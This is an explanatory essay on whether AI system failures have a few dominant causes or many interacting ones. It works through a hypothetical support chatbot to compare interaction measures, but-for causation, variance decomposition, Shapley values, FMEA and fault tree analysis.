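# Do AI System Failures Have a Few Dominant Causes or Many Interacting Ones?

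## What it means for a failure's causes to be separable

The causes of a system failure are separable when engineers can study them one at a time and still explain the failure. Researchers in reliability engineering and AI safety dispute whether this holds for AI systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems as parts of a deployed AI system, alongside the trained model. When such a system gives a customer wrong advice, the fault may be in one of these parts, and an engineer who finds it can repair it. Or each part may work about as well as its makers promised, and the failure may come from a combination nobody tried.

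Pan and colleagues describe a case in which no component appears to have failed in isolation. A maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. But an engineer who expects the retriever to return only current documents will say that the retriever failed. Whether the case has one cause or three depends on what each part is expected to do.

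### Failures, faults and factors

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service or, more simply, the system does not do what its owners want. A *fault* is a defect in a part, such as a bug or bad data, that can lead to a failure. Faults can lie dormant for a long time. For example, a wrong figure in a company's price list is a fault, but it causes no failure as long as nobody asks about that product.

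A *component* is a part that someone can change or replace separately, such as a model, a safeguard, or the retriever that looks up documents for the model. Avižienis and colleagues treat each component as a system with components of its own, down to the level where the analyst no longer needs more detail. A component's failure is therefore a fault in the system that contains it. If a search module returns the wrong page, the team that maintains the module would call that a failure, while the team that runs the whole product would call it a fault, which may or may not reach a customer.

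Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) apply these definitions to AI in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, listing flawed algorithms, poor model design and low-quality data among the faults. They also define a fault as *the* root cause of a failure, which implies, before any investigation, that each failure has only one. Avižienis and colleagues are more careful, noting that later examination often traces a system's failure to several coexisting faults.

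*Factor* is the broadest term and means any condition that can vary and may affect whether a failure occurs. Factors include defects, such as a faulty document, and conditions that are not defects, such as heavy traffic or an oddly worded question.

### An example: the support chatbot

Suppose a shop runs a customer-support chatbot. When a customer asks a question, a retriever picks a few passages from an index of the shop's documents, and a language model writes an answer from those passages and the conversation so far. The index is an earlier copy of the documents, so it goes stale when the shop changes a policy without rebuilding the index. Each customer's conversation is a session, and a long session gives the model much more text to take into account. The chatbot fails when its answer contradicts the shop's current policy.

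The system fails more often when the index is stale or the session is long, and most often when both are true. Each condition can be present or absent, so there are four situations to compare. Dividing the failures between the two causes would require the actual failure rates. The stale index is a fault in a component, but a long session isn't a fault, and engineers can't fix it by replacing a part because the customer decides when to stop typing.

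The system fails most when the index is stale and the session is long, but this doesn't show whether staleness and length make each other worse or cause failures separately. Staleness may spoil answers about policies that have changed, while length spoils answers to questions with many parts, so a long session on a stale index has both kinds of failure. Alternatively, length may make staleness more harmful. In a short session the model might warn the customer that a passage has an old date, but in a long session, with forty earlier messages in context, it might fail to do so.

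### Interaction and interaction order

An *interaction* is a case in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. For two factors that are each off (0) or on (1), MathWorld's *Interaction Effect* gives the measure

μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ − μ₀₁ + μ₀₀

where each μ is the average outcome in one of the four situations. If the result is zero, the effects are *additive*: the two factors together change the outcome by exactly the sum of what each changes alone. The US standards institute NIST works through a small case in *Cumulative residual standard deviation plot*, a page of its statistics handbook. The outcome is 2 with both factors off, 4 with the first on, 6 with the second on and 8 with both on. Since 8 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 0, there is no interaction. Had the last figure been 12, the measure would have come to 4.

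Whether two factors interact can depend on whether their effects are measured as differences or as ratios. In the same four numbers, the first factor adds 2 to the outcome whether the second is off or on, so there is no interaction in differences. There is one in ratios, because the first factor doubles the outcome when the second is off (from 2 to 4) but raises it by only a third when the second is on (from 6 to 8). Both results are correct, so a claim about interaction means little unless its author names the scale.

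Software testers usually ask how many conditions must hold together before a program fails. The *interaction order* is the number of factors that must take particular values together for a failure or an effect to appear. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven whose control module fails when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes. This failure has an interaction order of two because it requires both conditions.

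Only the factors that an analyst chose to vary count toward a failure's interaction order. The oven also needs electricity, but nobody counts that. An analyst could also split one condition, "the index is stale", into two, "the shop changed a policy" and "nobody rebuilt the index". The interaction order therefore depends on the list of factors, and two studies with very different lists may report different orders for much the same failures.

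### The but-for test

Interaction, as MathWorld defines it, concerns averages over many cases, so investigators of a single failure need a different concept. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes general causal statements ("smoking causes lung cancer") from statements about particular events ("the car's faulty brakes caused the accident"). The usual test for particular events is the *but-for test*, which counts a condition as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test for cause in fact in Anglo-American tort and criminal law.

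Suppose a shop's AI system gives a customer last year's refund terms forty messages into a session. The shop's engineers replay the conversation with an up-to-date index, and the answer is correct. When they ask the same question in a new session with the stale index, the answer is also correct. Changing either condition prevents the error, so the stale index and the length of the conversation are both causes.

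The but-for test has a well-known gap. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needs both, each is a cause, as with the refund terms. If either is enough, neither passes the test, because removing just one would not prevent the fire. Under Halpern's modified definition, as worked out in *Mathematical Explanations* (2024), the cause is then the lightning and the match together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law holds two culpable defendants liable even when either one's act would have sufficed alone.

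The but-for test can identify causes, but it does not divide a failure among them. If every wrong answer needed both a stale index and a long session, an investigator would attribute all of them to the stale index and also all of them to the long session. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question on the same index may get a wrong answer once and a right one the next time. Engineers therefore need many replays before they can put much trust in the test's result.

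### Three claims that come apart

The claim that AI failures are fundamentally simple could mean any of three things. *Concentration* means that a few kinds of cause account for most failures. *Low interaction order* means that each failure needs only one or two conditions. *Modularity* means that assurances about the components can be combined by some rule into an assurance about the system.

Concentration can be total even when the interaction order is high. Suppose every failure of the chatbot needs the same three conditions: a stale index, a long session, and a question about a policy that changed last month. That one combination accounts for every failure, but a tester who varies only one or two of the conditions and leaves the rest at their harmless values will see nothing go wrong. Once somebody finds the combination, the repair is easy, because removing any one of the three conditions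 ends all the failures. A program can also have an interaction order of one and no dominant cause. This would happen if it had a thousand unrelated bugs, each of which needed a single condition and produced a thousandth of the failures.

Low interaction order does not guarantee modularity either, because modular analysis fails when a failure's causes cross the boundary between components, even if the failure needs only one condition. Suppose the retriever writes dates with the day first and the model reads them with the month first. Each component meets its own specification, but a date such as 3 April in the retrieved passage is enough to produce a wrong answer. A failure that needs four conditions is still compatible with modularity if all four lie inside one component, where that component's own testers can look for them.

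Concentration can even work against modularity. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents (language models that use tools to complete a task over a series of actions) tended to fail together when they ran on the same model. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when two or more components fail from one shared cause. An engineer who multiplies the agents' separate failure probabilities, which is valid for independent parts, will underestimate the chance that all of them fail, even if each probability is correct.

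How concentrated failures appear also depends on how the analyst sorts them. Yu and colleagues sort AI failures into six layers, from the service that users see down to the hardware. With six categories, at least one must hold at least a sixth of the failures, regardless of what caused them. A finer sorting might spread the same failures over hundreds of distinct bugs. An engineer who knows that most failures come from bad data may still not know what to repair.

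### What depends on the answer

The most immediate consequence is for testing. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, which gives 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test. But if no failure needs more than four conditions, testers only have to cover every four-way combination of input values. Each test covers 4,845 of these, so about 20,000 tests may be enough. More generally, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, if all failures involve *t* or fewer factors, testing all *t*-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. Nobody knows *t* in advance, though. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and a long conversation with a chatbot is such a sequence.

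When a few kinds of cause account for most failures, a team can rank them and repair the largest first. Interaction complicates the ranking, because the value of one repair depends on which others the team has already made. If the chatbot fails only when the index is stale and the session is long, rebuilding the index nightly ends the failures, and limiting session length afterwards adds nothing. If the two effects add up instead, each repair helps by the same amount whichever the team makes first.

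The shop probably did not build its language model. Even if the supplier tested the model thoroughly on short sessions with current documents, those tests cover only one of the four situations, and the shop needs evidence about the other three. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how these arguments split a claim about the whole system into claims about its components. It argues that AI makes this method harder to apply, partly because suppliers can update a model outside the system owner's control. After such an update, the shop's evidence may be about a model it no longer runs.

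*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) dismisses claims that a component performs safely as "merely technical artifice" when they don't specify a context of use. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) offers a proof that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, when it takes a capability from each. Checking components one by one is therefore not enough to guarantee safety. The proof does not show how often such combinations cause trouble in practice, and it does not rule out a better rule of combination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes explicit contracts that state what each component assumes about its neighbours and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A supplier might promise correct answers for sessions under twenty messages with passages no more than a day old, and the shop could check whether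 its chatbot stays within those limits. The paper presents the theory for this as unfinished, particularly where a component's perception is probabilistic or its model changes.

### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence bears on all three claims. Mathematics can establish whether there is only one way to divide a failure among its causes when they interact. Engineering debates, including those over fault trees and failure mode analysis, concern modularity, which is about when an analyst can judge a system from its parts. Failure records from ordinary software show how many factors combined to produce each failure (its interaction order), but they cover only failures that people have already found and understood, which may not be representative of the rest.

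Controlled experiments can measure interaction directly. Researchers disturb a model's input in several ways at once, or repair one component and add another, and compare the outcome with the result expected from the separate changes. They learn only about the factors they chose to vary. Studies of AI agents start from runs that failed without researchers inducing the failure, and annotators look for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. These studies can show how much people agree on that step and whether correcting it does make the run succeed. Tallies of incidents in deployed systems can indicate whether a few causes account for most failures, though the result depends on who reports incidents and how the compilers define categories. An investigation of a single incident can show how its conditions combined in far more detail than a tally can, but it cannot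 establish how common that combination is.

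## The mathematics of dividing a failure among its causes

Suppose that the shop's engineers have measured how often the support chatbot contradicts current policy in each of its four situations:

| | Short session | Long session |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh index | 1% | 5% |
| Stale index | 5% | 25% |

These rates are made up, and treating them as exact makes it easier to compare methods. With both conditions present, the failure rate is 24 percentage points above the 1% baseline. The engineers want to know how much of that rise to attribute to the stale index and how much to the long session. Statisticians, epidemiologists and game theorists have devised methods for dividing it, which give different answers from the same four rates.

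### Differences or ratios

Each condition alone raises the failure rate by 4 points, from 1% to 5%. If the effects were additive, the two together would give a rate of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9%. The actual rate is 25%, so the interaction measure is 25 − 5 − 5 + 1 = 16 points, which is large. In ratios, however, there is no interaction, because each condition alone multiplies the rate by five and 1% × 5 × 5 is exactly 25%. Logistic regression, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success). The joint effect on the odds is about 1.2 times the product of the separate effects, which is a slight interaction.

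*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains that two factors that both affect an outcome must interact in differences, in ratios or in both. Saying that they interact on some scale therefore means only that both matter. In the tutorial's lung cancer data, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. Adding the effects predicts 1.5% for the last group, and multiplying them predicts 5.8%. The observed risk lies between these predictions, so the same data show a positive interaction in differences and a negative one in ratios.

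Differences are the right scale for deciding where to direct a limited repair effort. If engineers can look up current documents for only 1,000 of the conversations that would otherwise use the stale index, choosing long sessions would prevent 200 wrong answers and choosing short ones would prevent 40. The ratio is five for both, so it doesn't help them choose. The group with the higher ratio can even be the wrong choice. In one of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but a hundred doses cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second.

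Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work in epidemiology favours differences, partly for this reason, but researchers have habitually used ratios. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading journals in which only one reported an interaction in differences, and they suspect that the others used what their regression software printed. An engineer who runs a logistic regression on a chatbot's failures will also get ratios by default.

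Ratios are a better choice when engineers must predict a combination they haven't tested. Suppose a wrong answer requires two things: the retriever returns a bad passage, and the model passes it on without a warning. A stale index raises the chance of a bad passage from 10% to 50%, a long session raises the chance of a missing warning from 10% to 50%, and neither condition affects the other step. Multiplying the two chances gives the four rates in the table, so engineers who had tested the retriever and the model separately could have predicted the 25%. A 16-point interaction is therefore compatible with modular safety analysis, as long as the analysis multiplies the chances and the two steps are independent. If the engineers had instead added the separate increases in the failure rate, they would have expected 9% and might have approved a system that fails almost three times as often.

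The four rates cannot show that the chatbot works this way, since other mechanisms would produce them too. VanderWeele and Knol use a medical version of the two-step process to make the same point about biology, that a statistical interaction need not mean two causes physically affect each other. Some interactions, however, remain under any change of scale. If long sessions improved the answers when the index was fresh and worsened them when it was stale, the effect of session length would reverse whether it was measured as a difference or a ratio.

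### Why but-for shares exceed 100%

Of every 100 conversations with both a stale index and a long session, 25 fail. With a fresh index only 5 would, so the but-for test attributes 20 of the 25 failures, or 80%, to the stale index. The same arithmetic attributes 80% to session length, which brings the total to 160%.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced a model in 1976 that explains the surplus. *Educational note*, an introduction to epidemiologists' ideas of cause, says that in this model a "sufficient" cause is a combination of component causes that together produce the disease. Drinking contaminated water, for instance, is not enough on its own to cause cholera. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* specifies that the combination must be minimal, so that leaving out any one component prevents the outcome. When a case of disease needs three components, removing any of them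 would have prevented it, so the whole case can be attributed to each.

In one breakdown of the chatbot's 25 failures, 16 need both the stale index and the long session, 4 need only the stale index, 4 need only the long session, and 1 would happen anyway. A fresh index prevents 16 + 4 = 20 failures, and a short session also prevents 20. Both totals include the same 16 failures, so repairing both conditions prevents 24 failures, not 40.

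Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, work through a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease, 21 of which need both smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking alone would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos alone would prevent 25. The shares are 86% and 71%, or 157% together. (The paper prints 61% and 147%, which does not match its own counts.)

The chatbot's failure rates do not determine how many failures need both conditions. The same four rates would also result if 20 failures needed both, 4 could be caused by either one alone, and 1 would happen anyway. The engineers see each conversation in only one of its four situations, so they cannot tell whether staleness alone and length alone would spoil the same conversations. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, treat this as a general obstacle. Data show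 how outcomes vary in each situation, but usually not how the outcomes of a single case would be related across situations.

We can, however, set a minimum for the share of conversations that fail with both conditions but would succeed with either alone. VanderWeele and Knol show that, if the comparison between situations is fair, this minimum is the failure rate with both conditions minus the two single-condition rates. Here it is 25 − 5 − 5 = 15 conversations in every 100. It rises to 16 if neither condition ever prevents a failure.

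But-for shares also depend on how broadly an analyst defines a cause. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that an epidemiologist could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15 years old. An incident reviewer who lists "inadequate testing" as a cause could similarly attribute nearly every AI failure to it. Levine also argues that a share has no practical meaning unless some intervention can be named that would achieve the assumed reduction. The 80% for session length assumes that long conversations become short ones and nothing else changes. If the shop caps sessions at twenty messages and customers respond by pasting their old conversation into a new session, the cap will prevent far fewer than 80% of the failures.

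Giving each combination its own share is one way to bring the total back to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this with "causal pie weights", one for each class of sufficient cause. In the first breakdown of the chatbot's failures, 64% would go to the combination, 16% to each condition alone and 4% to neither. But this method doesn't divide the 64%, which is most of the failures, between the two conditions.

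### Dividing the variance

Statisticians often divide up the variation in an outcome instead of the outcome itself. The usual method is the *functional analysis of variance*, or functional ANOVA. Let f be the chatbot's failure rate, x₁ the state of the index and x₂ the length of the session. Then

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

where f₀ is the average rate, f₁ is the shift in that average once an engineer knows the state of the index, f₂ is the corresponding shift for session length, and f₁₂ is whatever remains. With more factors there is one such term for every set of factors. Each is the average of f for given values of those factors, minus the terms for all the smaller sets within it. If the factors vary independently, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add:

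Var(f) = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂

Dividing V₁ by the total gives the *first-order Sobol' index* of the first factor. Dividing V₁ + V₁₂ by the total gives its *total Sobol' index*, which includes every interaction involving the factor.

Suppose each condition holds independently half the time. The average failure rate is 9%. It is 15% when the index is stale and 3% when it is fresh, so f₁ is ±6 points and V₁ is 6² = 36. V₂ is also 36. The separate terms predict a rate of 9 + 6 + 6 = 21% when both conditions hold, 4 points below the actual 25%. The remainder is also 4 points in size in the other three situations, so V₁₂ is 4² = 16 and the total variance is 88. Each condition alone accounts for 41% of the total, which is its first-order index, and the interaction accounts for the other 18%. Adding the interaction gives each condition a total index of 59%. According to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition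 and Shapley effects* (2021), a large gap between the two indices indicates strong interactions.

These shares describe variation in the failure rate. The two conditions account for only about 11% of the variance in whether a particular conversation fails, and the rest comes from chance or other factors. The shares also depend on the scale. If the engineers take logarithms of the rates first, multiplying becomes adding and the interaction's share drops to zero.

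The shares also change with how often the conditions occur:

| Each condition holds | Stale index | Long session | Interaction | Total variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 37% | 37% | 27% | 7.7 |
| 50% of the time | 41% | 41% | 18% | 88 |
| 90% of the time | 48% | 48% | 3% | 63 |

The chatbot is the same in every row. A stale index and a long session together produce a 25% failure rate, and the interaction measure is 16 points. But an engineer at a shop where both conditions are nearly constant would find an interaction share of 3% and might conclude that the two causes hardly interact.

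### Lewontin's objection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument in 1974 about attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of the article, illustrates it with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, the number of bricks each man lays measures his contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. Analysis of variance measures how much of the deviation from the average is associated with each factor. Lewontin objects that this is different from measuring how much each factor contributed to the trait. The result is "local", meaning that it depends on which genotypes and environments happen to be common in one population at one time.

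He also warns that removing one source of variation does not always reduce the total variance. In the first row of the table, where each condition holds a tenth of the time, the total variance is 7.7. If the shop stops updating its index, the index is always stale and no longer varies, but session length now moves the failure rate between 5% and 25%, and the variance rises to 36. If the shop instead keeps the index always fresh, the variance falls to 1.4. Neither result can be predicted from the index's 37% share.

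Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects are additive, each factor makes the same difference whatever the level of the other, so effects estimated in one population hold in others. The shares can still change, because a condition that rarely varies contributes little variance. He thought researchers assumed additivity far too readily, and he called the belief that separate effects explain most of what we see, with interactions less important, a "pure a priori prejudice". He also did not accept a small interaction term as evidence for additivity, because studies over a narrow range of conditions usually underestimate interactions. His own evidence for interactions was thin. In measurements of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, many of the genetic types changed rank as the temperature changed.

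The argument applies to claims that a few separate causes dominate AI failures when those claims rest on variance shares. It doesn't show that the claims are false. Variance shares can still be useful to an operator whose conditions will stay the same and who only wants to know which condition goes with bad days. More than thirty years after Lewontin, Northcott extended the critique, arguing that analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, was more critical of Lewontin, objecting that his examples don't clearly separate statistical effects from measurable factors. This objection is fair in genetics, where researchers often cannot identify the genes or conditions behind an effect. It is weaker for the chatbot, because its engineers can look up the date of the index and count the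 messages.

Epidemiologists reached a similar conclusion through Rothman's model. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains that the strength of a component cause depends on how common the causes it acts with are. A stale index adds 20 percentage points to the failure rate in a shop where every session is long and 4 percentage points where every session is short.

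In an extreme case, a cause may have no share of its own. Gao and Zhao give the example of two factors that each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, where the outcome is their product. Each factor affects the outcome, but neither is correlated with it. The same can happen with the mismatched date formats from the earlier example. Suppose the retriever may write the day or the month first, the model may read either order, and failures occur only when the two disagree. If all four pairings are equally common, the interaction accounts for 100% of the variance. If 90% of the models read the month first, the retriever's share is 64% and the interaction's is 36%, although the fault is still a disagreement between two components.

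Functional ANOVA also needs the factors to vary independently, which they may not do in a real shop. A policy change makes the index stale and may also prompt longer conversations from confused customers. Statisticians have extended the method to dependent factors, but Gao and Zhao note that the resulting measures lose some of their good properties. Their own solution requires the analyst to draw a diagram of which factors cause which. For example, if one video is an unauthorised copy of another, the two are perfectly correlated, and only someone who knows which came first can credit the original.

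### Shapley values

Game theorists faced a similar problem in dividing the winnings of a team whose members achieve more together than apart. Lloyd Shapley's solution of 1953 is to let the members join in every possible order, record how much each adds on joining, and take the average. For a factor i among n factors, where v(S) is the rise in the failure rate when only the conditions in the set S are present, the *Shapley value* is

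φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over all sets S that leave out i.

The chatbot's two conditions can be added in two orders. If the index goes stale first, staleness raises the failure rate by 4 points, from 1% to 5%, and the long session then raises it by 20 points, from 5% to 25%. In the other order, the long session adds 4 points and staleness adds 20. Each condition's average is (4 + 20) / 2 = 12 points, and the two averages sum to the total increase of 24 points. Giving each condition its own 4 points plus half of the 16-point interaction produces the same result.

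If the engineers now fix one of the conditions, the failure rate falls from 25% to 5%, a drop of 20 points rather than the 12 given by its Shapley value. Fixing the other condition afterwards removes only 4 more. A team that used Shapley values to forecast the benefit of its next repair would therefore be wrong about either repair. The error grows with the number of conditions. If a failure needs ten conditions at once, each gets a tenth of the blame, yet removing any one of them prevents the failure entirely, so a failure that is easy to repair can look as if it had ten minor causes.

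Like interaction order, the values depend on how the analyst lists the factors. If the engineers split staleness into a changed policy and an index that nobody rebuilt, three factors share the 16-point interaction. The chatbot is the same, but the long session's value drops from 12 points to 9.3, and the two halves of staleness receive 7.3 points each, or 14.7 together before rounding.

Equal division is a convention about fairness, and it may be a good way to divide a bill. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, distinguishes between asking "what if?" and asking "why does it happen?" A team choosing its next repair is asking "what if?", and the four failure rates give the answer directly. For this chatbot, the problem disappears on a ratio scale, because each condition multiplies the failure rate by five and each repair divides it by five, whichever repair comes first.

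*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains that splitting each term of a functional ANOVA decomposition equally among its factors produces Shapley values. The paper also compares the separate effects that ANOVA estimates with explanations from SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. A Shapley value combines shares of the ANOVA terms, so it includes any error in how an interaction term represents a mechanism, and the size of that term can't be recovered from the Shapley value alone.

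### Dividing a model's drop in accuracy

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, used Shapley values to divide a deployed model's drop in performance among its causes. A model often does worse in a new setting because the data differ from those it learned from, and they may differ in several ways at once. For example, patients may be older, and the relation between symptoms and outcomes may also have changed. Zhang and colleagues estimate how the model would perform if only some of these shifts had occurred, by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble the new setting. Each shift's share of the drop is the change in performance when that shift is added, averaged over the orders in which the shifts could be added.

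The method requires a causal diagram of the data. Zhang and colleagues show why with two invented settings in which a model's error rises by exactly the same amount, once because the inputs change and once because the outcomes do. No method could assign the blame correctly from the size of the rise alone. The method also assumes that the data include every variable in the diagram, that the shifts are independent of each other, and that the old data contain at least some cases like the new ones. The computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of shifts, so larger numbers of shifts call for approximations.

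In the main case study, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care with data from hospitals in the Midwestern United States and tested it on hospitals in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data, so they knew that age was one of the shifts. The model's Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. They then added older patients to the training data and trained a new model. Its performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the drop between regions shrank by 36.6%. (These percentages repeat the digits of the two Brier figures, which may be a coincidence or a slip.)

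The method therefore found a shift that the researchers had planted, and acting on it helped. But the repair removed more of the drop than the 29.5% Shapley share suggested, so the share did not predict the repair's effect. This isn't a clean test of the share, because retraining produces a different model, and the difference need not come from interaction.

Zhang and colleagues solve by hand a simplified case in which both the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes shift. The change in the inputs does a different amount of damage under the old relation than under the new one, and its Shapley value is the average of the two amounts. The stale index's 12 points are likewise the average of 4 and 20.

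Gao and Zhao use causal diagrams to address a related difficulty, which is that factors can influence each other. Their method doesn't require the listed factors to determine the outcome completely, so it suits language models, whose output is partly random. Some quantities, such as how many of the chatbot's failures need both conditions, still can't be determined from any amount of data without further assumptions.

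### Twenty factors

With two conditions, the engineers could measure all four rates. A deployed system has many more conditions. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,048,555 possible interactions, one for each set of two or more conditions, including 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Measuring an interaction requires four failure rates for a pair, eight for a triple and over a million for all twenty conditions.

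Incident reports contain very few of these rates. Suppose the shop's chatbot has 100,000 conversations, and each of its two conditions holds independently in a tenth of them. On average, 1,960 will fail: 810 with neither condition, 450 with each condition alone and 250 with both. An analyst who sees only the failures would see that 41% involved neither condition and 13% involved both, even though conversations with both conditions fail 25 times as often as those with neither. To work out the rates, the analyst would also need to know how many conversations went well under each combination of conditions.

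VanderWeele and Knol's tutorial covers "case-only" methods from epidemiology. From the failures alone, an analyst can calculate (250 × 810) / (450 × 450) = 1 and correctly conclude that there is no interaction in ratios. This works only if the two conditions are independent across all conversations, including the successful ones missing from the data. The calculation also doesn't measure the 16-point interaction in differences, which is the one that matters for choosing repairs.

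Keeping records of the successes solves that problem, but some combinations of conditions still occur too rarely to give precise failure rates. In 1,000 conversations, only about ten will have both a stale index and a long session. A failure rate estimated from ten conversations has a standard error of around 14 percentage points, nearly as large as the interaction. If each of the 20 conditions holds independently in a tenth of conversations, a particular set of three will occur together in one conversation in 1,000, and a particular set of five in one in 100,000.

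Analysts therefore have to assume that most interactions are zero. If they rule out interactions among three or more factors, they have 211 numbers to estimate (a baseline, 20 separate effects and 190 pairs), and a large log can provide enough data for that. The assumption may be reasonable, but it depends on the scale, since an interaction that is zero when effects are measured as ratios is usually not zero when they are measured as differences. And because such an analysis excludes larger interactions from the start, it cannot be evidence that failures need only one or two conditions.

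A good fit is also weak evidence that analysts have understood a failure. Suppose a failure occurs exactly when three conditions all hold, and each condition holds independently half the time. Functional ANOVA assigns 43% of the variance to the three conditions separately, 43% to the three pairs and 14% to the triple. Analysts who left out the triple would still account for 86% of the variance and might reasonably think they had understood the failure. To find out that it requires all three conditions, they would have to remove one condition at a time and see whether the failure still occurs.

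## Engineering arguments for and against analysing safety part by part

Engineers have to judge many systems before any failure rates exist, so they reason from the design. They list what could go wrong with each part, work out the consequences, and combine the results into a judgement about the whole system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, name failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis as the most common methods. FMEA traces how the failure of each part would affect the system, while fault tree analysis works back from a system failure to its possible causes.

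Suppose the shop puts two automatic checks between its chatbot and the customer. Each check compares a draft answer with current policy and blocks the answer if they conflict. The system now has four components: the retriever, the language model and the two checks.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, divide FMEA into five steps. The analyst splits the system into components, writes down what each is for, and lists the ways it could fail to do it (its *failure modes*), with the cause and effect of each. The fourth step is to score every failure mode from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and to multiply the scores into a "risk priority number". The last is to choose countermeasures. With made-up scores, part of the table for the chatbot might look like this:

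| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect if everything else works | Scores | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Returns an outdated passage | Stale index | The model warns the customer that the passage is old | 2 × 4 × 3 | 24 |
| Language model | Leaves out warnings about old passages | Long session | None, because the passages are current | 1 × 4 × 4 | 16 |
| First check | Passes a wrong answer | Ambiguous policy wording | The second check blocks the answer | 2 × 2 × 4 | 16 |

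Every failure in the table looks minor because the analyst considered each one assuming everything else worked. The table has no row for the dangerous case, in which an outdated passage goes out without a warning and ambiguous wording defeats both checks. Sulaman and colleagues describe this focus on single causes as a general limitation of FMEA. An experienced analyst may notice the combination and add it, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to look for it.

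The priority numbers can also distort differences in risk. In Sulaman and colleagues' analysis of a car's collision avoidance system, a failed switch from automatic to manual braking scores 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker impersonating a sensor scores only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, although the severity is the same. Sulaman and colleagues call the number misleading in such cases. Their probability scale runs from 0.01% (a score of 1) to 50% (a score of 5), so a 5,000-fold difference in probability becomes a fivefold difference in score. The priority numbers can help a team decide what to discuss first, but they don't measure risk.

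### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. The analyst picks a system failure, the "top event", and identifies what would cause it. The analyst joins these causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or an AND gate if all must occur, then breaks each cause down in the same way until only basic events remain.

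For the chatbot, the top event is that a customer receives a wrong answer. The tree can be written as

[(outdated passage AND no warning) OR misreading] AND first check misses AND second check misses

where "misreading" means that the model gets a current passage wrong. The analyst next finds the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest sets of basic events that cause the top event. There are two here. One consists of an outdated passage, a missing warning and a miss by each check, and the other of a misreading and a miss by each check. The size of a cut set is the interaction order of that failure, counted in the analyst's own list of events.

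Fault trees therefore represent combinations, a point that critics of part-by-part analysis often overlook. DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, argues that "reductionist" methods miss interactions between parts. Its examples are FMEA and a close variant, and it does not discuss fault trees. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* defines cut sets in terms of component failures, but an analyst can also include a condition that is not a failure, such as a long session.

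Engineers can also use a fault tree to calculate the probability of a failure. Suppose a draft is wrong if the model misreads a passage, or if it draws on an outdated passage and also omits a needed warning. If the model misreads 1% of passages, draws on an outdated one 10% of the time and omits the warning 10% of the time, about 2% of drafts are wrong. If two checks each miss 1% of wrong drafts, about 2 answers in a million reach a customer with an error. Both results assume that all these events are independent.

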